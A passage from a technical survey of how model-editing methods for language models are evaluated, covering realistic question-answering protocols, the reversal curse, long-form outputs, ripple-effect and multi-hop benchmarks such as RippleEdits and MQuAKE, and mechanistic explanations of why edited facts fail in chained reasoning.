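Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested how much of model editing's published success remains when edited models answer questions normally. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing question-answering datasets, including one of real Google searches. GPT-4 identified the subject of each question and wrote a paraphrase. The researchers edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly, starting from a fresh copy each time, so every score reflects a single edit.

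The experiments covered Llama-2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B with six editors: fine-tuning, MEND, a corrected version of ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. GRACE and WISE store their edits in added memory and leave the original weights unchanged. MEND did not run on Llama-3.

The realistic protocol differs from the usual one in four ways. The prompt instructs the model to answer the question, the model generates each token from its own previous output, the answer runs until the model produces a period, a line break or an end marker, and GPT-4o-mini judges whether the answer is correct. Across all models and editors, the average score on the edited questions fell from 95.6% under the usual protocol to 38.9% under the realistic one, and the average on paraphrases fell from 77.9% to 35.1%.

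Those averages include GRACE and WISE, which mostly scored near zero. The four editors that change the weights averaged about 56% on the edited questions and 49% on the paraphrases. This drop of roughly seven points is much smaller than the one caused by the change of protocol. The drop from rewording was larger on CounterFact, where a ROME-edited Llama-3 answered 87.7% of the edit prompts correctly but only 49.1% of the rewordings.

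Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the protocol at a time, using 3,000 QAEdit questions and Llama-3. Their scores on the edited questions, in percent and arranged cumulatively, show where the loss occurs.

| Scoring procedure | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual protocol | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Add an instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
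| Drop teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Replace token matching with a judge | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Let the answer run to its natural end | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For fine-tuning, ROME and MEMIT, scores drop most when the model is left to finish its answer. One edited model, asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, wrote Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen's name repeatedly. Another, asked when April Fools' Day ends, began with the target answer and continued: "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". The judge's instructions count repetition as an error, so some of the drop reflects edited models that give the right answer but don't stop there. This is a real fault, but a different one from failing to recall the fact.

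### Newer editors on paraphrases

Since then, several groups have let models write freely after thousands of edits. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, took facts from a corrected version of MQuAKE, wrote each edit as an unfinished sentence and tested it again as a question. With AlphaEdit, Llama-3.1 8B completed 60.4% of the sentences correctly and answered 51.4% of the questions. Qwen2.5 7B did better on the questions (38.9%) than on the unfinished sentences (20.1%), perhaps because a chat model handles a question more naturally than an unfinished sentence.

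Their own editor, GLIME, reached 80.0% and 81.2% on the questions. In each step, it trains the model on a new fact, three earlier edits, and pairs of better and worse replies to unrelated prompts. Without the earlier edits, the Llama score on questions fell to 63.3%, and without the reply pairs it fell to 74.5%. Much of the gain on rewordings therefore came from retaining old edits.

On CounterFact, edited models still do much worse on rewordings than on the edit prompts. After 3,000 edits to Llama-3 8B Instruct, the best reported setting of *KLOD* (2026), an editor designed to leave other predictions alone, gave the exact new answer on 99.6% of edit prompts and 61.6% of rewordings. A competing editor, LocFT-BF, scored 99.8% and 53.0%. Both editors were tested with free generation, so teacher forcing cannot explain the near-perfect scores on the edit prompts.

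### Reversed questions

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE for the reversed case. For 25 relations whose reversal has a single answer, they asked the reversed question directly and also as a yes-or-no question. For 20 others, such as authorship, where one writer has many books, they used only the yes-or-no form. They kept only cases in which the unedited model knew the original reversed fact and did not already give the edited one, so every unedited model scores zero on the reversed tests. A later revision of the paper added Llama-3 and Qwen-3. These are the scores for Llama-3 8B on the first group of relations, in percent:

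| Editor | Edit prompt | Paraphrase | Reversed question | Reversed, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.4 | 90.0 | 0.3 | 9.4 |
| ROME | 98.7 | 92.7 | 0.2 | 34.9 |
| MEMIT | 97.7 | 92.8 | 0.2 | 28.9 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.5 | 91.4 | 0.9 | 30.2 |
| In-context editing | 98.0 | 93.5 | 51.8 | 76.8 |

Results were similar on Qwen-3 8B, with 0.3% for ROME and 48.2% for in-context editing. For most editors, the probability of the desired reversed answer stayed the same or fell after the edit, as expected if the prompt doesn't involve the edit key. The yes-or-no scores also fit this explanation, because "Whether the capital of England is Paris?" contains "Paris", which the edit can act on.

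The same failure occurs in fine-tuning. Lukas Berglund and others found that a model fine-tuned on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", which they named the reversal curse. One explanation is that models store the two directions as separate memories. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) studied training methods that overcome the curse and found that they work only when training explicitly makes the model predict the source entity. Even then, the models appeared to store the two directions separately.

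Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* that the limit is not fundamental. In a bilinear representation, a relation acts like a matrix linking subject and object vectors, so the model can read it in either direction. Edits carried over to the reversed fact in models that had acquired this structure by training on a relational dataset, but not in models without it. A model's ability to answer a reversed question after an edit may therefore depend on how it learned its facts as well as on the editor. The near-zero scores on Llama-3 and Qwen-3 suggest that ordinary pretraining does not produce this structure.

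An editor can also write the reversed fact separately. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, did this in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words and can attend in both directions. In these models, the first attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's vector, so a paraphrase changes the key even when the new words come after the name. Their editor averages the keys over many partly masked versions of one statement and adds an association whose key is the new object. On BAKE, correct answers to reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% in LLaDA-8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% in Dream-7B. Published editors for ordinary models gain less than three points. The improvement supports the explanation based on keys, but the models did not infer the reversed fact from the forward one, because the editor wrote both.

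### Long answers

An edited model's high score on predicting the next few words reveals little about how well it will write a whole article. In *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024) asked edited models to write two passages for each edit, one about the subject and one about something closely related. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for instance, the model wrote about the tower and about the Champ de Mars, the park beside it. Each prompt listed properties to mention, such as city, country and architect.

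Graduate students rated passages written by an unedited Llama-2 7B Chat, the same model after ROME edits, and humans who treated the edit as true. They rated the ROME passages close to the human ones in reflecting the edit, but rated the unedited model's passages higher on most other qualities.

Rosati and colleagues then trained a smaller model to give ratings on the same seven-point scale and applied it to 300 edits per method. For Llama-2 7B Chat, consistency with the edit rose from 2.2 without editing to 5.4 after ROME, while consistency with previously true facts about the subject fell from 3.5 to 1.9. In-context editing scored 4.7 and 3.4 on these two measures. Results on short tests correlated only weakly with the ratings for consistency with the edit (0.10 to 0.17) and hardly at all with those for consistency with other facts.

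The worst passages show that an edit can succeed and still spoil an answer. After MEMIT changed the French writer Paul Guimard's birthplace to Russia, the model described a Russian cosplayer born in the 1980s. Another passage credited the iPod to Nintendo and, one sentence later, to Apple.

This study has two weaknesses. The human raters agreed poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.348 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The measure of factual consistency also penalizes changes that should follow from an edit. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, for example, its country should change too. The factual score therefore mixes ripple effects with spillover, and Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that some drift is desirable.

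### Are the prompts artificial?

Critics can fairly object that people don't talk to a model in unfinished sentences like CounterFact's, or ask it whether Paris is the capital of England. Yang and colleagues raise the first objection themselves and introduced QAEdit to address it. QAEdit could be harder for reasons unrelated to editing, but the same change of protocol also cut the average on zsRE from 95.6% to 43.8%, so the scoring explains most of the decline. They describe their study as an existence proof of flawed evaluation and don't claim to have tested every method.

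Gu and colleagues argue that a length mismatch biases the judge, since most target answers have fewer than five tokens while evaluators often let the model write up to 512. But Yang and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human graders better than exact matching did. In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the judge gave AlphaEdit a higher score on reworded questions than exact matching did (77.8% against 67.8%) and gave another editor, RLEdit, a lower one.

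A model may resist a deliberately false edit, such as "Paris is the capital of England", more than a genuine update. Rosati and colleagues compared edits that overwrote a known fact with edits that added a new one, and found differences too small to change their conclusions. They still recommend moving toward edits that correct real errors, as QAEdit later did. Xu and colleagues extended the reversal test to 902 edited definitions of concepts and found the same asymmetry. A ROME-edited Llama-2 7B reproduced 99.8% of the new definitions but accepted only 35.2% of the reversed statements.

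Some reversed questions are unfair for a different reason, because more than one answer can be correct. One BAKE edit makes Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love". A model that still names Ed Cobb when asked who wrote the song has not clearly contradicted the edit, because songs can have two writers. This objection does not apply to capitals, and it cannot explain scores below 1%.

A single weight edit works for most paraphrases that keep the subject's name, but on realistic tests the model gives a clean answer only about half the time. Long answers usually include the new fact but often contradict it or drift away from the subject. Weight edits to ordinary models fail on reversed questions unless the question also names the subject. The key mechanism predicts uneven results for aliases. The high paraphrase scores are not evidence against this, because those tests keep the subject's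 name.

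## Whether the new fact reaches its implications

A model can pass every paraphrase test without updating the facts that depend on the edit. Two benchmarks from 2023, RippleEdits and MQuAKE, test whether the model updates those facts, and many later papers reuse one or both.

### Six tests for one edit

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, treat a model's knowledge as a graph of triples, where the object of one can be the subject of another. For an edit δ, they define the ripple effect *R*(δ) as the set of other triples that the model must add, change or delete to describe the world after the edit. They call the size of this set the edit's severity. Changing Rome's country from Italy to France is a severe edit, because the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city also change, while giving the musician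 Prince another sibling is much less severe.

*R*(δ) can be very large, so Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two links of the edited subject or object. They sort the tests by six criteria, and the table shows how each one applies to the edit that makes Santos a British citizen.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | For Santos |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Facts that follow from a rule about the relation, such as symmetry | A list of British citizens includes him |
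| Compositionality I | A chain from the subject through the new object gives a new answer | The capital of his country is London |
| Compositionality II | A chain from another subject, through the edited one, ends at the new object | The coach of Portugal's 2016 European champions is a citizen of the United Kingdom |
| Subject aliasing | The new fact holds under the subject's other names | His full Portuguese name gives the same answer |
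| Preservation | If the relation allows several objects, adding one leaves the others in place | If he has gained a second citizenship, he is still Portuguese |
| Relation specificity | Facts about the subject that do not depend on the edit stay as they were | He was born in Lisbon |

Citizenship is hard to test on two of these criteria. Logical generalization has little to check because few other facts follow strictly from a person's citizenship, whereas changing someone's mother also changes their siblings, aunts and uncles. Preservation depends on whether the edit replaces the old citizenship or adds another, which can't be determined from the triple alone. Cohen and colleagues apply that criterion only when the edit adds an object. The last two criteria check that facts stay the same, so they measure spillover rather than ripple effects.

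Cohen and colleagues built RippleEdits from Wikidata, a public database of triples. They took 2,000 recently added or changed facts, 1,000 random facts, and 1,000 facts about subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages. These total 4,000 edits, although the paper's abstract gives 5,000. The recent facts are true, but for the other two groups they made false edits by substituting an object of the same type, such as London for Paris as the capital of France. They wrote rules and question templates by hand for 54 relations, which gave an average of 19 to 27 test questions per edit. In a sample of 200 questions, all made sense and 98.5% were grammatical.

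Hand-written rules limit how many kinds of implication a benchmark can cover. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) generates its rules automatically. It extracts the entities from existing test questions, builds a knowledge graph around them and derives the rules from the graph. This yields 4,090 question-answer pairs from one dataset and 4,805 from another.

### RippleEdits scores

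Cohen and colleagues tested MEND, ROME and MEMIT on GPT-2 XL, and some of these editors on GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and the 7-billion-parameter version of the original LLaMA. They also tried in-context editing, putting a sentence such as "Imagine that the mother of Prince would have been", completed with the new name, before the test question.

They counted an edit only if the model gave the new object when asked directly, and a test question only if the model had answered it correctly before the edit. The model could write up to 20 tokens, and an answer passed if it contained the right object under any of its names. The scores for LLaMA, in percent, are:

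| Criterion | ROME, recent | ROME, random | ROME, popular | Prompt, recent | Prompt, random | Prompt, popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 16.7 | 54.3 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 71.1 | 57.2 |
| Compositionality I | 47.8 | 35.5 | 37.4 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 85.1 |
| Compositionality II | 50.0 | 49.5 | 16.2 | 85.0 | 80.3 | 67.6 |
| Subject aliasing | 93.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
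| Preservation | 97.6 | 17.8 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Relation specificity | 59.3 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 77.9 | 69.6 | 78.0 |
| Average | 60.8 | 48.7 | 49.4 | 82.8 | 82.5 | 81.3 |

Subject aliasing and preservation raise the averages. Without them, ROME's average on popular subjects falls from 49 to 24, and the prompt's average falls from 81 to 72. The preservation scores are also uncertain, because the benchmark has on average less than one preservation question per edit.

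Alias scores were at least 86.8% for every model and editor, which is higher than the key mechanism would suggest. This is probably partly because the filter keeps only aliases under which the model already knew the old fact. Many of the aliases may also be longer or shorter forms of the same name, with similar keys. A description such as "the coach of Portugal's 2016 European champions" counts as Compositionality II instead, where ROME scored between 16% and 50% on LLaMA.

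Logical generalization was harder when the edited subject was popular. ROME's score on GPT-J was 53.8% for random subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest this is because a popular subject has more facts that depend on the edited one. On GPT-2 XL, MEND did better than ROME at logical generalization (39.1% against 26.5%) but much worse on the two kinds of composition (17.0% and 13.6%, against about 38% for ROME on both).

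Stating the new fact in the prompt beat ROME by an average of 29 points on LLaMA and more than 10 on GPT-NeoX. This suggests that the models could often draw the inference when given the new fact. ROME's results improved with model size, but a larger model isn't the only way to get better inferences, since LLaMA with the prompt did about as well as GPT-3, which has 25 times as many parameters.

However, ROME was slightly ahead on recent facts in GPT-NeoX (71.4% against 69.9%). The comparison is also limited because each method was tested only on the edits it had made successfully, so the two sets of scores may come from different edits. Cohen and colleagues left out GPT-2 XL and GPT-J for the prompt method because at most 20% of the edits were testable on these models.

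The model repeated its old answer in only a minority of failures. Cohen and colleagues labeled 200 wrong answers from LLaMA edited with ROME. The model gave the original object in 20.5% of them, declined to answer in 45%, with phrases like "unknown" or "a mystery", and gave another wrong object or unrelated text in 34.5%. With the prompt, it declined in 71% of the failures. An edit can therefore disrupt the old implication without replacing it with the new one.

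### Multi-hop questions in MQuAKE

Answering a multi-hop question requires chaining two or more facts. Zhong and colleagues give the example "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?", whose answer should change after an edit that makes Rishi Sunak prime minister. Sunak is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but is not named in the question.

Zhong and colleagues built the questions from chains of two, three or four linked facts in Wikidata, using 37 relations and the most common fifth of its entities. They kept only chains whose individual facts GPT-J could recall. A two-link question about Santos asks who is head of state of his country of citizenship, and a three-link question asks whom that head of state married. GPT-3.5 wrote three versions of each question, and a model passes if it answers any of them correctly.

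The counterfactual part of MQuAKE has about 9,200 questions, each with at least one false edit in its chain of facts. Most researchers use a sample of 3,000, which originally had equal numbers of two-, three- and four-hop questions. The temporal part has 1,868 questions whose answers changed because of real events.

Models edited with existing methods generally did well when Zhong and colleagues asked for the edited fact directly, even in other words, but very badly on multi-hop questions, whose answers depended on that fact. In the corrected version of the paper, unedited GPT-J answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions correctly, and GPT-J edited with ROME answered 7.4% (first reported as 43.4% and 7.6%). The fair baseline is 40.5%, not 100%, because even unedited GPT-J often failed to chain facts it knew.

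Those scores come from editing the facts for one question at a time. Zhong and colleagues also edited the facts for 100, 1,000 and 3,000 questions together, and accuracy fell as the number grew. It also fell for MeLLo, their alternative method, which stores edits outside the model, splits a question into smaller ones and looks up a relevant edit for each.

### Errors in the dataset

Some of that decline came from the data. *DeepEdit* (2024) found that, when a researcher applies all the edits in the 3,000-question sample together, 998 of the expected answers become wrong because of edits meant for other questions. *DeepEdit* removed those questions and kept the other 2,002. Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, a different team from the one that built MQuAKE, confirmed the count and showed how it grows:

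| Questions edited together | Edited questions with a conflicting answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 265 |
| 2,000 | 619 |
| 3,000 | 998 |

The conflict does not arise with one question at a time, so it cannot explain ROME's 7.4%. Zhong, Lu and colleagues also report that up to 76% of questions in the temporal part are corrupted, but that figure applies to unedited questions. The same problem occurs in the counterfactual part, where one edit makes the actor Kamal Haasan an American citizen while the expected answer to an unedited question still relies on his real citizenship. The original protocol scored only edited questions, so this problem did not affect its results.

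Missing information is more serious for ROME's score. In 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three versions of the question leave out part of the chain. One chain goes from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions ask only about Mohler's religion. An unedited model could still give the expected answer if Mohler shares his employer's religion. After an edit to his employer, even a model that updated everything properly would fail. If the unedited model had passed all 672 cases and the ROME-edited model had failed them all, they would account for about 22 points of the 33-point gap between the two. The real share is probably much smaller, since the unedited model failed most questions.

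Zhong, Lu and colleagues corrected errors in the data and retested several methods that store edits outside the model's weights. With 1,000 edited questions and the Vicuna model, MeLLo's score rose only from 14.4% to 14.6%. Their own method, GWalk, which stores the edits as a graph and looks up one link at a time, rose from 36.1% to 57.4%. The errors had therefore lowered the stronger method's score more than the weaker one's.

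They also warn that some methods may score well because the dataset is narrow. PokeMQA, for instance, trains its helper components on MQuAKE questions that are not in the usual test sample. On a repaired version with separate training and test questions, it correctly answered 30.8% of the edited training questions and 3.3% of the edited test questions.

A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model followed the right chain of facts. If an edit changes Santos's nationality from Portuguese to British, a model that ignored the edit would still correctly answer that his country is in Europe. *PokeMQA* (2023) introduced a stricter measure, hop-wise accuracy, which counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is right. This measure can only be used with methods that write out those answers. *CaKE* (2025), which evaluates a newer editor on three versions of MQuAKE, reports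 both final-answer and hop-wise accuracy.

### Newer models

On newer open models, ROME and MEMIT still insert a new fact much more reliably than they carry it through to its implications. Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, tested both methods as ways for an attacker to plant false statements. They measured edit success and portability, which is the score on questions whose answers follow from the edit. The models are the Instruct versions, and the scores are percentages.

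| Model | Editor | Edit success | Portability | Portability before editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | ROME | 99.1 | 58.4 | 22.1 |
| Llama-3 8B | MEMIT | 72.1 | 38.7 | 22.1 |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 87.2 | 53.9 | 25.5 |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 89.6 | 56.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ROME | 99.4 | 56.0 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 56.2 | 21.9 |

The last column matters because the unedited models already passed more than a fifth of the portability questions. ROME raised edit success on Llama-3 by 77 points and portability by 36, less than half as much.

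Fu and colleagues tested editors on MQuAKE with Llama-3 8B, Falcon3 10B and Qwen3 14B. They report neighborhood success, which they appear to treat as a measure of multi-hop inference. On Llama-3, ROME scored 60.4% on this measure and 80.3% on the edited facts themselves, while AlphaEdit scored 73.6% and 97.1%. On Qwen3, neighborhood success was 70.2% for ROME and 76.7% for AlphaEdit, again lower than their scores on the edited facts.

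In these tests, weight editing often outperformed in-context editing. IKE, an in-context editor that uses worked examples, scored between 64% and 65% on all three models, and AlphaEdit scored higher on each. The advantage Cohen and colleagues found for prompting in 2023 may therefore not hold generally, though they used a different prompt and measure. Fu and colleagues' method, which retrieves the relevant edits and trains the model to reason over them step by step, reached about 92%.

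These scores are far above ROME's 7.4% on GPT-J, but they do not establish progress since 2023, because results from different papers are hard to compare even when they name the same model, editor and benchmark. *Model Editing with Graph-Based External Memory* (2025) reports an average of 26.3% for ROME on GPT-J with MQuAKE, more than three times the figure from Zhong and colleagues. Comparisons within one paper are safer. In the same paper's tests on GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 38.5% on two-hop, 30.3% on three-hop and 16.7% on four-hop questions. The paper's own editor, HYPE, scored higher at each length but also declined, from 43.6% to 22.8%.

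### What the benchmarks leave out

RippleEdits tests chains of up to two links, and MQuAKE up to four. Accuracy falls with each added link, so longer chains are probably harder, but neither benchmark measures how much harder. RippleEdits also applies one edit at a time, and Cohen and colleagues leave the combined ripple effects of several edits to future work.

Both benchmarks also need a definite answer to every question, which excludes most of what a person would infer from a new fact. A British citizen probably speaks English and has probably lived in Britain, but neither follows logically. Similarly, in Cohen and colleagues' introductory example, Lionel Messi's move to another team may change his country of residence, but a player can live across a border from his team. Relation specificity can even penalize a sensible inference. If the rules do not list a person's languages as dependent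 on citizenship, a model loses points for concluding that Santos now speaks English, because that answer is supposed to stay the same after the edit.

The filters also remove cases in which the model lacked the surrounding facts before the edit. For recent facts, only 29% of the RippleEdits questions were usable with GPT-2 XL and 44% with LLaMA, compared with 71% and 87% for popular subjects. The filter is reasonable for judging an editor, but people often want to edit a model because something is new to it. After an edit that names a newly appointed minister, the model may have no information about that person's education, family or party, and it will fail questions about them however well the editor works. Wikidata also has gaps, so some real consequences of an edit never become test questions.

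## Why an edited fact is recalled but not reasoned with

After an edit, a model may state that Fernando Santos is a British citizen and correctly name the British head of state, yet name the president of Portugal when asked for the head of state of Santos's country. Researchers have proposed three explanations: the model's layers look up the two facts in the wrong order, the edit stores the new fact in a form that the next lookup cannot use, or the tests require an answer without letting the model work through the steps first. More than one of these could be true, and they apply to different editing methods and questions.

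### Does the second lookup start too late?

A transformer runs through its layers in a fixed order, once for each token it generates. To name the head of state of Santos's country in a single pass, it has to retrieve "United Kingdom" in one layer and the head of state in a later one. If it retrieves "United Kingdom" too late, the layers that could have supplied the head of state have already run.

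Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for this sequence in six unedited models with 32 to 80 layers. They generated 82,020 two-hop queries from Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where John Lennon is the bridge entity and Yoko Ono the answer. A model could answer this correctly by associating "Imagine" directly with Yoko Ono, without chaining the two facts. They therefore dropped every query that a model still answered correctly after they deleted the song or the word "performer".

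The experiments used Patchscopes, a technique for finding what a hidden state encodes. The experimenter copies one hidden state from the query into a different prompt, which lists several names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model fills the placeholder with a description of John Lennon, the hidden state encoded John Lennon. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge entity first became readable at the word "Imagine" around layer 8, and the answer at the last word of the query around layer 17. The order was the same in the other models.

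Biran and colleagues collected queries on which a model recalled each fact correctly on its own but got the combination wrong. In four of the six models, the bridge entity appeared in later layers for these queries than for the successful ones, by three layers in LLaMA 3 8B. In the other two it appeared slightly earlier, so lateness cannot fully explain the failures. They then tried back-patching, which copies a hidden state from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so that it passes through the intervening layers again. For up to 66% of the failed queries, some choice of layers produced the right answer. This is an upper limit on what a fixed repair could do, because a query counts as repaired if any pair of layers works.

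This order also seems to hold only for short chains. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, applied Patchscopes to two-, three- and four-hop MQuAKE questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. On two-hop questions they found the expected order. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the end of the question around layer 4, before the first bridge entity became readable at the subject, around layer 6. They propose that early layers recall many loosely related facts at once and later attention layers select among them, so a chained question fails when the recall or the selection is too weak. They count shortcuts as a kind of early recall, whereas Biran and colleagues removed shortcuts before they started, which may explain some of the disagreement. The evidence on long chains is thin for GPT-J, which answered only 42 four-hop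 questions correctly.

### Writing the fact into several layers

Both of those studies examined knowledge that the models already had. If layer order matters for edits too, an edit to the first fact in a chain should work best in an early layer, and an edit to the second fact in a late one. He et al. tested this with ROME on GPT-J, using 240 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact comes first and 359 in which it comes second. Their prompt showed the model short direct answers to discourage it from reasoning aloud. The table gives the percentage of two-hop questions answered correctly and, in the last column, how often neighboring subjects in CounterFact kept their old object.

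| Layers edited | Edited fact first | Edited fact second | Average | Neighbors unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 17.0 |

The results in the single-layer rows are in the predicted direction, but even the best position for a second fact yields only 10%. He et al. attribute this low figure to the decline in paraphrase generalization at later layers, which hurts any edit made there.

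Redundant Editing, a proposed remedy, computes a separate ROME edit for each of several layers and loads all the edited matrices into the model together, so that the fact is available wherever the chain of reasoning uses it. With six layers edited, average accuracy rose by 15.5 points. The whole gain came from questions in which the edited fact comes second. On questions in which it comes first, accuracy fell from 28.3% to 23.3%.

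The damage elsewhere was severe. The text became repetitive, and the share of neighbors that kept their old object dropped to 17%, probably because each layer adds the full change, whereas MEMIT divides one change among its layers. The damage also suggests that the gain may not come from chaining facts. When the edited fact comes second, the right answer to the two-hop question is the new object, so a model that gives the new object in answer to almost anything would do well without chaining any facts. On the same questions, accuracy on the unedited first fact fell from 74.9% to 50.1%, which is consistent with a model that has become less discriminating.

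He and colleagues measured a related fault when the edited fact comes first. They deleted the new object from the model's candidate answers and checked how many more questions it then got right. In the unedited model, the intermediate answer blocked 3.2% of the answers that would otherwise have been correct. This rose to 29.8% after an edit at layer 5 and to 55.8% after the six-layer edit. The edited model had often ranked the right final answer second, behind the new object.

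### Editing the route as well as the fact

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, argue that storing the new fact is not enough, because chained questions use additional components in the middle and late layers that single-fact questions do not use. Their editor, MCircKE, tries to find the circuit containing these components and train them too. A circuit is the small set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that accounts for a particular answer.

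In the running example, which the paper also uses, the editor starts with a prompt that asks for the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the same prompt with Lionel Messi in his place. It estimates how much each connection contributes to the difference between the two answers and keeps the few thousand that contribute most as the circuit (10,000 in GPT-2 XL). It then trains on the single edited statement using LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. The editor allows these additions only in modules that belong to the circuit.

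The table shows their results on MQuAKE, in percent. The LoRA row shows results for the same training without the restriction to a circuit. CaKE edits a model by fine-tuning it on practice questions that another language model writes for each edit.

| Editor | GPT-2 XL, single fact | GPT-2 XL, multi-hop | Qwen2.5 7B, single fact | Qwen2.5 7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 52.9 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 31.2 |
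| ROME | 61.5 | 12.5 | 85.8 | 39.0 |
| CaKE | 76.7 | 40.5 | 84.5 | 35.4 |
| MCircKE | 73.9 | 49.0 | 87.9 | 46.2 |

The choice of which connections to edit affects multi-hop accuracy. On 1,000 cases with GPT-2 Large, MCircKE answered 67.7% of the multi-hop questions, compared with 39.3% when it could change the whole model, 26.0% when it could change only feed-forward blocks, and 15.1% when it could change only an equally large random set of connections. Its advantage is smaller on the newer Qwen2.5, where it is seven points ahead of ROME and its accuracy is still 42 points lower when the model has to use the edited fact than when it only has to recall it.

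Using MCircKE also requires knowing the inference in advance. It locates the circuit with a multi-hop prompt that chains facts from MQuAKE, but someone who updates a person's citizenship rarely has a list of the questions that will depend on it. MCircKE is therefore more useful as evidence about where chained recall happens than as a practical fix.

Zhao and colleagues partly support the idea that a model recovers the bridge entity first and the final answer second. In GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers, they restored one attention head at a time in a corrupted run. The median layer was 23 for heads that mainly helped recover the bridge entity and 31 for heads that mainly helped recover the final answer. But 31 of the 54 heads with a noticeable effect contributed to both, so the two steps are not cleanly separated.

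### A word to say or an entity to read

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that the second lookup still works after an edit and that the failure comes from how fine-tuning writes the first fact. Fine-tuning trains the model to output "United Kingdom" at the end of a sentence. To look up the head of state, the later layers need the internal state that the middle layers would produce if the model had just read "United Kingdom". Training the output does not necessarily produce that state.

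The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of composition, which RippleEdits tests separately and MQuAKE mixes. If the edited fact comes last, as in a question about the nationality of the coach of Portugal's 2016 European champions, the answer is "United Kingdom", the same words the edit trained. If it comes first, as in a question about the head of state of Santos's country, the United Kingdom is only an intermediate step, and the answer doesn't appear in the edit. In the MQuAKE sample that Shi used for Qwen2.5 7B, 241 of 300 two-hop questions end in the newly written object, and the three models tested answer between 81% and 89% of such questions correctly after plain fine-tuning. An overall multi-hop score can therefore be fairly high even when the model is mostly repeating the trained answer.

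For the harder kind, Shi used 213 MQuAKE questions in which an edited fact comes before an unedited one. The model had to answer within ten tokens, which left no room for visible reasoning.

In the patching test, the experimenter first gives the unedited model the sentence "This is about the United Kingdom" and stores its hidden state at the last token of the country's name, at each layer. The experimenter then gives the edited model the two-hop question, which refers to the bridge entity by a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Fernando Santos". At the last token of that phrase, the experimenter replaces the hidden state with the stored state from the same layer, changing nothing else. If the model now names the right head of state, the second lookup was intact and only its input was wrong.

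On unedited models, the replacement helped in the early and middle layers and did almost nothing in the late ones, as the layer-order account would also predict. In Qwen2.5, layers 2 to 10 were the best places to insert the entity, and the model kept using that position until about layer 24 of 28. In fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the replacement raised accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version of the 213 questions from at most 0.28 to about 0.54, while inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave no more than 0.20. The repair was less complete in fine-tuned Llama-3 8B, where accuracy reached 0.35 to 0.45, compared with 0.57 when the same replacement was made in the unedited model.

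Shi also measured the distance between the bridge's hidden state *h* and the reference state *e*, as ‖*h* − *e*‖²/‖*e*‖². At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, this distance was 0.70 before editing and 0.79 after fine-tuning, so the edit moved the bridge slightly further from the new entity. Many wrong answers are consistent with this account. After an edit that makes Yulia Lipnitskaya a citizen of Latvia, the fine-tuned model gives the official language of her country as "Latvia". Between 25% and 56% of the errors by fine-tuning and CaKE repeat the new object in this way.

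The proposed editor, LEGIBLE, adds this distance to the training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + w\left(\frac{\|h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o)\|^2}{\|e_t(o)\|^2} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{keep}}\right)$$

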